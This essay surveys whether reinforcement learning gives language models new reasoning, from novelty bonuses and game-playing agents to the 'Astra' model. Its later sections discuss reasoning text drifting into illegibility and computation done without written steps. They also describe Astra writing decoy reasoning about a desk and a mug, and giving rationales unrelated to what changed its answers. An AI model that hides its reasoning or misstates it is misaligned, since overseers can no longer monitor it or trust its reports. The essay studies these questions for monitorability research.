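Curricula and hints require someone to find suitable problems or knowledge. A novelty bonus instead gives the model extra reward for responses unlike its others. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured novelty using the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a response to get a single list h, and gave the response a bonus of

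hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other responses in the group share. For example, if seven of eight responses have the same h, of length 1, and the eighth has an h perpendicular to it, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7 and the eighth gets about 1.

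Tuyls and colleagues added a multiple of this bonus to the usual reward and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. On AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved with 256. It also matched or beat the starting model at large k on all three mathematics benchmarks they tested, so the bonus prevented the usual loss at large k.

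On MATH, ordinary GRPO made responses more likely under the starting model, as sharpening would, while GRPO with the bonus made them less likely. This is some evidence that the bonus moved the model away from its pretraining prior, but unusual wording would lower the likelihood too, even if the method were ordinary.

Even when every rollout in a group fails, their bonuses differ, so the update is no longer zero. The model then learns to produce different failures, which helps only if some of them are closer to a success. This may be why incentives for variety did not help on the graph search task. The bonus also compares a response only with others from the same batch, so the model can keep earning it for an approach it tried in earlier batches.

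The bonus also depends on pretraining because the network's own hidden states determine which responses count as different. In a test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to choose varied responses from a large pool. Stronger models almost always found a correct answer with fewer checks this way than with random choices, but some of the weakest did worse. Responses sampled at a high temperature were an exception, probably because incoherent text can also look novel.

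### How far the weights move

Many small steps could carry a model far from its starting point, but published training runs seem to stay close to it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested this by replacing trained models with a linear approximation. A network's logits normally depend on its parameters in a complicated way. The approximation assumes that each logit changes in a straight line:

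new logits ≈ old logits + (slope at the starting parameters) × (change in parameters)

When this approximation works well, training has mostly reused features that the network already had, which researchers call lazy training. Nguyen and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the trained models with those of the approximation. The KL divergence was only 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained with RL, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The internal features of the RL models had also changed much less.

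They link this to primacy bias, the tendency of early training to hinder later learning. In a small experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, they pretrained a network on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then applied GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Coverage fell during GRPO when the network had been pretrained on uneven data, but not when it started from random parameters.

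They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems of varying difficulty, after removing those that RL had not solved. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems produced slight gains on two benchmarks, while training on easy problems reduced all three scores. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the run on hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier problems. But on problems that the starting model had never solved, pass@128 kept rising, and the linear approximation became less accurate. So RL can move a model away from its starting point, although in this run the model got worse at easier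 problems as it moved. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' finding that training on already solved problems lowers pass@256 fits the same pattern.

The linear approximation describes the network's parameters and features, and a small change in these can greatly change behavior. If training raises the logits of ten unlikely tokens by 2 each, a response that needs all ten can become e²⁰, or about 485 million, times more likely. A linear change in the logits can therefore make a very rare strategy routine.

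The KL divergences above compare predictions for the next token, and these small differences also add up over a response. If the divergence were 0.05 at every token, it would total 50 over 1,000 tokens. The approximation could therefore match the trained model closely at each token and still produce quite different complete responses. A single early choice can matter even more, as Olmo-3-7B's two-token opening showed without any change to the weights.

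Gan and Isola (2026) showed in *Neural Thickets* how much behavior varies close to a pretrained model's weights. They made altered copies of a model by adding small random numbers to all its weights, tested each copy on a task, and took a majority vote of the best copies' answers. This method, RandOpt, uses no gradients, yet it mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO given the same amount of training computation. With 2,000 altered copies of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it reached 70 percent accuracy on Countdown.

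The comparison favors RandOpt, because it combined 50 answers while the PPO and GRPO models usually gave one. When those models also combined answers by voting, they reached about 79 percent on Countdown. The altered models that improved most on one task often got worse at others. Helpful alterations were more common in larger models, and the method failed on an unpretrained network and on the very small GPT-2.

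Many of these nearby "experts" differed in shallow ways. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola found that correcting the answer format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, and solving problems it had previously got wrong accounted for 12.3. The improvement leveled off as they tried more alterations or larger models. They leave open whether dramatically new skills lie near the pretrained weights or require a longer search further away.

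Distance in weight space is not enough to determine how much RL can change a model's reasoning. The public RL runs stayed close to their starting weights. Many different behaviors exist near those weights, but most of the ones that researchers have examined appear to be selected from what the model learned in pretraining. A model can also be close to the start of its latest run but far from its original base model. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two of the four RL models that Nguyen and colleagues examined, started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1.

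### From one generation to the next

Small steps can also add up across models through distillation. If the next model trains on the reasoning of a model trained with RL, it may need only a few examples to learn a strategy that the first model took millions of rollouts to find. RL on the next model then starts from that strategy.

The individual parts of this process are well documented. For example, R1's cold start used responses from R1-Zero, and Olmo-3's mid-training used reasoning from QwQ. In a November talk, Lambert described modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new responses, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the developer trains on the results.

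Copying can also take much less compute than searching. Gan and Isola had their 50 best altered models answer 500 training problems, then fine-tuned the original 1.5-billion-parameter model on the responses to the harder ones. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8 to 74.9 percent, close to the 76.4 percent that the 50 models reached by voting together. The extra training used about 2 percent as much compute as the search.

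It is less clear that a further round of RL finds much more. Yang compared 20 public RL models with the reasoning models they started from, which had already been improved by distillation. Yang counted a problem as unsolved by a model if the model finished eight responses to it and all were wrong. For each pair, Yang took the RL model's score on problems the starting model hadn't solved and subtracted the starting model's score on problems the RL model hadn't solved. This net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most improvements came from finishing within the token limit or being right more consistently.

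Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. After resampling or a reading of the solutions, that difference held up for only 3.5 percent of them. A human confirmed ten reasoning steps from a random sample of those that seemed new after RL, but nine of the ten also appeared in the starting model's responses. These results don't suggest that public recipes take a large new step each time. They may not apply to frontier training, because 18 of the 20 models had at most 7 billion parameters.

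Many generations of RL and distillation could conjecturally build up ways of reasoning far from anything in human text. The studies described here cover only one or two handovers from one model to the next, and none follows a single procedure through a long series of models. Such a series would need new discoveries in each generation, because distillation roughly preserves how often the teacher uses a strategy. If an unusual method appears in 1 percent of the teacher's examples, the student will tend to use it about 1 percent of the time until something favors it.

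Developers also choose which responses to pass on to the next model. DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's responses for the cold start, which would tend to remove an unfamiliar style even when it worked. But a developer who kept every correct response to the hardest problems would pass on an unusual method whenever it was the only one that worked, and the next model would use that method often from the start.

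## What does reinforcement learning find without human examples?

Most of the models discussed so far learned from human text before RL, and Shen and colleagues' chess models learned from human games. In several other games, researchers have started RL from random play, so that no human examples could limit what it found.

### Go from random moves

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, trained much as reasoning models do now. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through RL. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters and no knowledge of Go except the rules.

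AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and computes a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that the search has rarely tried, as the bonus in UCB-VI does. Training then adjusts the network to match how often the search chose each move and to predict who won the game.

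Unlike GRPO, AlphaGo Zero can deliberately examine a move to which the network gives a low probability, and raise that probability if the move turns out to lead to a good position. It also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it might try any legal move.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to 0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, slightly fewer than the 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's training, although each game took much more computation because of the search.

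Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human games. It predicted 54.3 percent of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the imitation network within its first day of training. They thought this suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be playing in a qualitatively different way from people. Yet it chose the professional's move about half the time, in a game that often offers hundreds of legal moves.

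Some of what AlphaGo Zero learned was familiar to human players. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. It later rediscovered several standard corner sequences and came to prefer some variations that were new to professionals. It was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early.

The imitating network had no RL, so the comparison with it does not show that human examples hold RL back. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. But Master also used handcrafted features, so its human starting point may not explain the defeat. Master had already beaten top professionals 60 games to 0, so any limit imposed by that starting point was well above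 human level.

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more board games.

### Why self-play escapes rare reward

A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half its games, however badly it plays. Even two players who move at random produce a winner, because the rules of Go can score any final position. Training therefore starts with a success rate near one half, where the slope p(1 − p) is largest. The opponent improves along with the player, so the success rate stays near one half while the games get harder, without anyone having to design a curriculum.

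A program that writes random text has no such advantage when asked for a proof. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10^460 possible texts of 100 tokens, and almost none of them is a proof. Having two such programs compete would not help at first, because both would fail and a proof checker would not show which had come closer.

Reinforcement learning works in Go without human examples because every completed game earns one of the players a reward, not because Go has fewer possibilities than text. AlphaGo Zero's network has 362 possible outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, so there are up to about 10^512 sequences of 200 moves, which is more than the number of 100-token texts.

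| Task | Choices per step | What determines the reward | Reward for random behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Up to 362 | The rules score the final board | A win in half of games |
| StarCraft II | About 10^26 | A player loses when all its buildings are gone | Probably few decisive games |
| Collecting a log in Minecraft | Keyboard and mouse actions | The game records the item | About one success in 10^18 attempts |
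| Writing a proof | About 40,000 tokens | A proof checker accepts or rejects it | Practically none |

Checking a result takes little compute in Go and in formal mathematics, but Go's rules also make it easy to look ahead because they determine the exact position after every move. AlphaGo Zero could learn to estimate the value of unfinished games from millions of finished ones. A random writer has no successful proofs to learn from, so it can't learn to value unfinished proofs in the same way. Essays and business plans have no reliable automatic check even when they are finished.

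### StarCraft, 2019

Winning half its games is not always enough for an agent to learn to play well without human examples, as StarCraft II showed. StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, taking thousands of actions per game. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from 971,000 human replays before RL, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this human data mattered.

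| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating agent | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

A program that never acts is rated 0 on this scale, and the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent is rated 418. The agent without human data was therefore weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent. The tests used one map and less training than the full system received, so a much longer run from random play might have done better.

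Vinyals and colleagues explain why new strategies are hard for RL to find. Suppose a StarCraft agent fights well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more games, so RL will discourage aircraft before the agent learns to use them. This happens even though self-play supplies plenty of reward. Imitating human games gave AlphaStar a range of complete strategies, and a penalty for departing from human play helped keep them in use.

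Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league that included earlier versions of its agents and agents that specialized in finding weaknesses. Some agents weighted potential opponents by x(1 − x), where x was the agent's chance of winning. This is the same expression as the slope of the success rate, and it favors opponents at about the agent's own level.

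The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players, while agents trained by imitation alone ranked above 84 percent. RL therefore improved the agents a great deal, but it relied on human play to guide its exploration.

### Diplomacy, 2021–2022

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need one another's support to win it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to play a version of the game in which players cannot talk, using no human data. Its way of playing was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

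Self-play rewards an agent for doing well among copies of itself. In a two-player game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against people as well as copies. With seven players, there is no such guarantee. Copies can settle on conventions about whom to support and when, and these conventions can fail when the other players follow different ones.

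A later agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. In a 2022 tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

### Minecraft, 2022

In Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks, collect materials and craft tools, with no opponent of equal skill to keep their success rate near one half. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), agents play with a keyboard and mouse at 20 actions per second. To collect a log, an agent facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. If it attacks half the time at random, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18.

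The internet has many videos of people playing Minecraft, but they do not show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer the actions from the images. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, then trained an agent to imitate the players in those videos.

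RL trained the agents to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which takes a long series of steps. They earned a reward for each item along the way.

| Starting point for RL | Furthest progress |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | Almost no reward, and never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of general video | Mined iron ore and crafted furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| The same, plus further imitation of early-game video | Crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of episodes |

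Rewarding each step did not help a random learner in Minecraft because, unlike the first dial of a combination lock, the first step was too hard for it to find. Baker and colleagues suspect that the second agent failed similarly at a later step, because it was too unlikely to try smelting even when it had the materials.

Here too, reinforcement learning worked better when a KL penalty kept the agent close to the pretrained model. Without the penalty, the agent with the best start got no further than simple wooden items. While learning to collect logs, it probably forgot how to make later tools before it could get any reward for them. The agent trained with the penalty succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time, but the task usually took skilled players more than 20 minutes, and the agent reached the two previous stages, an iron pickaxe and diamonds, more often than the human players did.

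### The case for starting from reward

Despite these results, some researchers think that language models should rely less on human data. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things people do but is unlikely to take it far beyond human ability. They want agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, and they expect that some ways of thinking are more efficient than human language. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through RL. AlphaProof shows how far RL can extend human examples, but because it started from them, it doesn't show that a system can do without them.

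In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare today's language models to the original AlphaGo. They suggest that learning to predict text traps language models in a "local minimum" of reasoning, from which RL cannot easily find better ways to reason. They tested whether models could apply familiar algorithms in two obscure programming languages, Brainf\*\*k, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, in which programs run along paths on a grid. The prompts explained the rules of each language. The table gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models, only one of which, o1, had extensive RL for reasoning.

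| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print two letters, after ten examples | 13% | 65% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print two letters, after ten examples | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorials | 0% | 0% |

These two 2024 models could not reliably use a known algorithm in an unfamiliar notation. Their failures do not show that pretraining was the obstacle, because no model in the test was trained with RL from the start. If anything, the large gains on Brainf\*\*k suggest that RL after pretraining can improve this kind of transfer.

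Han and colleagues' experiment with Go on a 9 × 9 board is more direct. They trained one agent from random play. Another first imitated strong human players, then trained by RL with a KL penalty that kept it close to human play. The first agent won 66 percent of the games between them, and 92 percent when the penalty was five times as strong. But they accept that both agents could reach the same policy with unlimited training and no penalty, so the result is stronger evidence against staying close to human play than against starting from it.

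Some researchers argue that language models need a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, because without one they drift into gibberish that still earns reward. But *DAPO* left out the penalty and its model still improved at mathematics, so this is not always true. In StarCraft and Minecraft, the penalty helped. It seems to hurt when self-play can find better strategies on its own, and to help when the agent would otherwise lose skills it has not yet had a chance to use.

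In a third experiment, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to identify perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89 to 93 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers followed by RL lowered it to 80 percent, because the model learned to answer immediately and then never wrote the reasoning steps that RL could have reinforced. Fine-tuning on examples without reasoning steps can therefore keep RL from finding a useful procedure, although both versions started from a model pretrained on text.

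Han and colleagues agree that RL from scratch is infeasible in ordinary language because the space of possible texts is too large. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, then gradually enlarging the vocabulary. To move to language, they would keep the middle layers of the network and replace or retrain the layers that handle input and output. They acknowledge that collecting experience this way may take too many resources and that skills learned on artificial tasks may not carry over.

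### What developers have built so far

Silver and Sutton, who wrote the 2025 essay, have since founded separate companies to pursue these ideas. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously, but it isn't evidence that the approach works. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton co-founded, as aiming to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

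Induction Labs tested a narrower version of the idea by letting a model choose what to explore and training it on the experience it gathered. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on a terminal benchmark kept out of its training. This is evidence that a model's own exploration can produce useful training data, but it doesn't show that a model can learn without pretraining.

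*RLP* (2025) moves RL into the last phase of pretraining. The model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of a document, and its reward is

log p(next token | text and chain of thought) − log p(next token | text)

The model gets a positive reward when its reasoning raises the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Any document can supply such rewards, and a slightly useful thought gets a small one, so the model can learn without first solving a whole problem. With this method, the average score of a 12-billion-parameter model on a set of benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 61.3 percent. However, the model had already learned to predict text before this training, and the reward still depends on how well its reasoning predicts what the document's author wrote.

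## Do heavily trained models reason in unfamiliar ways?

Frontier language models still start from human text, but some now get far more reinforcement learning than R1-Zero did. If reward leads models to unfamiliar ways of reasoning, these models are the most likely to show it, though readers can easily mistake unusual wording for unusual reasoning.

Some users find the jargon of Anthropic's Claude models hard to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. This is an ordinary thought in strange wording. If the reasoning itself were unfamiliar, people would not recognize or could not follow its steps even in a clear translation. A model can also do part of its reasoning without writing it down, so its text may be clear but leave out how it reached the answer.

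### Text that people cannot read

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read partly because it switched between English and Chinese. Bilingual people also switch languages, so this is a fairly mild change in wording. The switching may have helped a little, because R1 performed slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language.

Some later examples are harder to interpret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. In a discussion of the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant says that models newer than OpenAI's o3 produce such fragments less often or not at all, while another replies that METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest otherwise. Both are relying on a small number of published excerpts.

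DeepSeek-R1 allows a better test of whether strange passages help, because anyone can run it. In one experiment, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual answer choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how hard each chain of thought was to read, and many were gibberish. That experiment ran R1 through a hosting company called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated it with another host, Novita, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

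| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is less readable) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions where Targon's text was least readable, 78 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of Novita's answers to the same questions. Most of the gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how Targon ran the model, not from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so neither host can be compared with an official version.

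The researcher behind the first experiment accepted this criticism, but noted that unreadable text could still help a model, even if readable text would help more. Nostalgebraist did not run the test this would require, which is to cut off responses where the gibberish begins and see whether accuracy falls. The scores are also rough, because GPT-4o may have marked down some readable but hard-to-follow text.

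### Shorter text, familiar steps

Reasoning can also become very condensed while remaining readable. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning text from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with text from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Claude models on competition mathematics, difficult questions from many subjects, and programming. Astra's text was the shortest. A standard file-compression method also shrank it the least, which suggests that it contained little repetition.

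In one problem, Astra subtracted one equation from another and wrote that this "gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3". Sol wrote out the difference, factored it, and noted that b and c were unequal before concluding that a + b + c = 3. Astra used the same method but left more unstated, including that b and c are unequal.

Luo and colleagues sorted the steps into seven kinds, such as planning, exploring and verifying. The models used broadly similar kinds of steps and differed mainly in how much they wrote down. Astra also took a more direct route, with less trial and error. By this measure, the models differed much more in their wording than in their procedures. But the seven kinds come from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems, so this method would probably classify an unfamiliar procedure as one of them.

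The text was also a stand-in for the models' own reasoning, which their developers keep hidden. For two open models, this text resembled the real reasoning, but outsiders could not check whether the same was true for Astra. Astra also did a small amount of separate hidden reasoning, which may contain some of the steps missing from its text.

When Luo and colleagues gave Astra's reasoning to other models, strong models could use it with little loss of accuracy. Weaker models sometimes failed to give an answer that the text contained. This suggests that Astra writes in a shorthand that capable models can expand. If it were a private code, strong models should have had trouble with it too.

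### Why the wording changes

The compressed wording may have developed because it is useful. A limit on length would favor shorter text, as the token limit favored macros in the grammar experiment. But text can also get shorter without such a limit. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80 percent more tokens than Sol to perform similarly, but people don't take this as evidence that Sol is harder to interpret.

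Models can also use unreadable text without being trained to write it. *On Language Drift* cites a method that uses only prompts to compress text into a form that people cannot read but language models can still interpret.

Another explanation is that the wording drifts because the reward doesn't constrain it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) includes drift among the ways reasoning text could become unreadable. Korbak adds that models already use some words idiosyncratically, though it is unclear how much this matters for monitoring.

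*On Language Drift* proves that supervised fine-tuning limits drift, because the model has to keep predicting a fixed set of examples. The paper also proves that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach under RLVR. It suggests that developers of frontier models may therefore be unable to make reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance.

That conclusion depends on how the paper measures drift. It uses the KL divergence between people's responses and the model's, and it counts the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that people get a problem wrong 40 percent of the time, and that a model writes exactly as they do but gets it wrong only with probability ε. Its drift is then

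0.6 × ln(0.6 / (1 − ε)) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / ε)

This is about 4.9 when ε is one in a million and 10.4 when ε is one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. A model that always wrote correct solutions in perfect English would have infinite drift, only because it never made the mistakes people make. According to the paper, the drift in its proof can come entirely from the answers. So the proof does not show that better reasoning has to become harder to read.

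The paper's experiments are more direct evidence. When the starting model could not already do a task, its wording drifted further under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning. Separate RLVR runs with the same starting model and data also developed different wording. These differences would be expected if the changes served no purpose, but useful codes could also differ between runs, since many would work equally well.

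### Why written reasoning stays close to human language

When a model reasons in text, it writes each word and then reads it back to work out what comes next. Pretraining taught it how people use the word and what usually follows from it, so giving the word a new meaning requires changing both how the model writes it and how the model reads it.

For example, a model might save space by writing "lantern" to mean "try small cases first". At the start of training, it would almost never write "lantern" when solving a mathematics problem, and if it did, it would probably continue with something about lamps. If it wrote the word in 0.1 percent of responses and then tried small cases in 1 percent of those, it would do both in one response in 100,000. That response would earn no more reward than one that expressed the same idea in plain English.

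Leaving out "the" is much easier, because the model can still read the sentence without it. Many small omissions can add up, which may explain why reasoning text becomes terse more readily than it turns into a new language.

The right training text can overcome these habits. Wang and colleagues made "chicken" a cue for reasoning by editing the text that the model learned to predict. Networks that start with random parameters have no such habits. *On Language Drift* cites a 2018 experiment in which simple agents, trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, invented a code of abstract symbols to communicate with one another.

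Pretraining constrains reasoning in hidden states less directly than written reasoning. It scores a model on the tokens it predicts, not on the calculations behind them, so even a base model's internal steps need not resemble a person's. In reinforcement learning, the model still has to sample a successful response, but the gradient then adjusts the calculations in all the layers, so the model does not have to find a better calculation by chance. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because it compares only token probabilities, and two networks can produce the same probabilities through different calculations.

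Pretraining still matters because the hidden calculations start from the pretrained weights. In the public training runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning changed the networks' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

The design of the network also limits how much a model can work out internally. As Korbak explains, transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. While an ordinary transformer computes a token, information moves only upwards through its layers. To bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it. A network with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of work in a row before it writes a token, but up to 100,000 over the course of writing 1,000 tokens.

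A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, much less than a hidden state, which consists of thousands of numbers. A model that fed its hidden states back into its lower layers could do long calculations without putting the intermediate results into words.

### What changed in OpenAI's Astra

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

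OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses the technique. But he said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). In the example with 100 layers, doubling the depth would add only as many steps in a row as writing one more token. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out any long series of steps that depend on earlier ones.

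The evidence about how Astra behaves is firmer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before release, found its style more compressed than Sol's but generally understandable. More of its phrases were unclear, though AISI expected some to make sense with more context. AISI also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less readable late in long tasks.

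The larger change is in what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. AISI estimated that, with no written steps, Astra has a 50% chance of correctly answering a competition mathematics problem that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the equivalent time was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI also found mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it still depends on written reasoning for some problems.

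Even reasoning text that is easy to read can be a poor guide to how Astra reached its answer. In one test with health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. In another test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about something else. In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer.

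The cause of these changes is less clear. OpenAI found that Astra became better at controlling its own chain of thought during reinforcement learning, for example by avoiding certain words when told to. This control was correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase in control, but that does not show what caused the increase in unwritten reasoning.

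Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, links the increase in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining. If that is right, pretraining keeps a model's words close to human language but has also made it better at reasoning without words. More computation in hidden states would then be weak evidence that reinforcement learning had moved the model away from its pretraining prior.

These findings do not show that Astra uses procedures people would not recognize. When a model skips written steps, it may still use the method it would have written out, just as someone may do long division mentally the same way as on paper. It may also use a quite different method, and the text can't show which.

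### New mathematics in autumn 2026

Models' achievements are another possible sign of unfamiliar reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

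A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

These results show that AI can find new mathematics, and Moshkovitz's judgment is good evidence that the Unique Games proof contains a new idea. But a new construction does not require a new way of reasoning. If mathematicians know 1,000 techniques, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to apply five of them in a row, and people have tried only a tiny fraction. A model could use familiar habits, such as trying small cases, checking the results and backtracking, to find a sequence that works.

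OpenAI also released the Unique Games proof in Lean, so a computer can check each step, even if the proof as a whole is surprising. But the proof doesn't show how the model came to try the construction.

The number of attempts matters too. For Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours. If each agent had tried one idea per hour, together they would have had a 95 percent chance of finding an idea that a single attempt had only a one in 290,000 chance of producing.

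Agents can go much further if they keep partial results. A proof checker can confirm each intermediate result, or lemma, once an agent proves it. The attempts needed for each lemma then add up instead of multiplying, just as a combination lock takes far fewer tries if each dial clicks when it is correct. But the checker can't determine whether a lemma will be useful, so the agents also need a good idea of what to prove.

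The models may have learned to find good ideas and plans through reinforcement learning, but better pretraining, worked solutions in mid-training and the software that coordinated the agents could also have helped. Even the origin of the Navier–Stokes method is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

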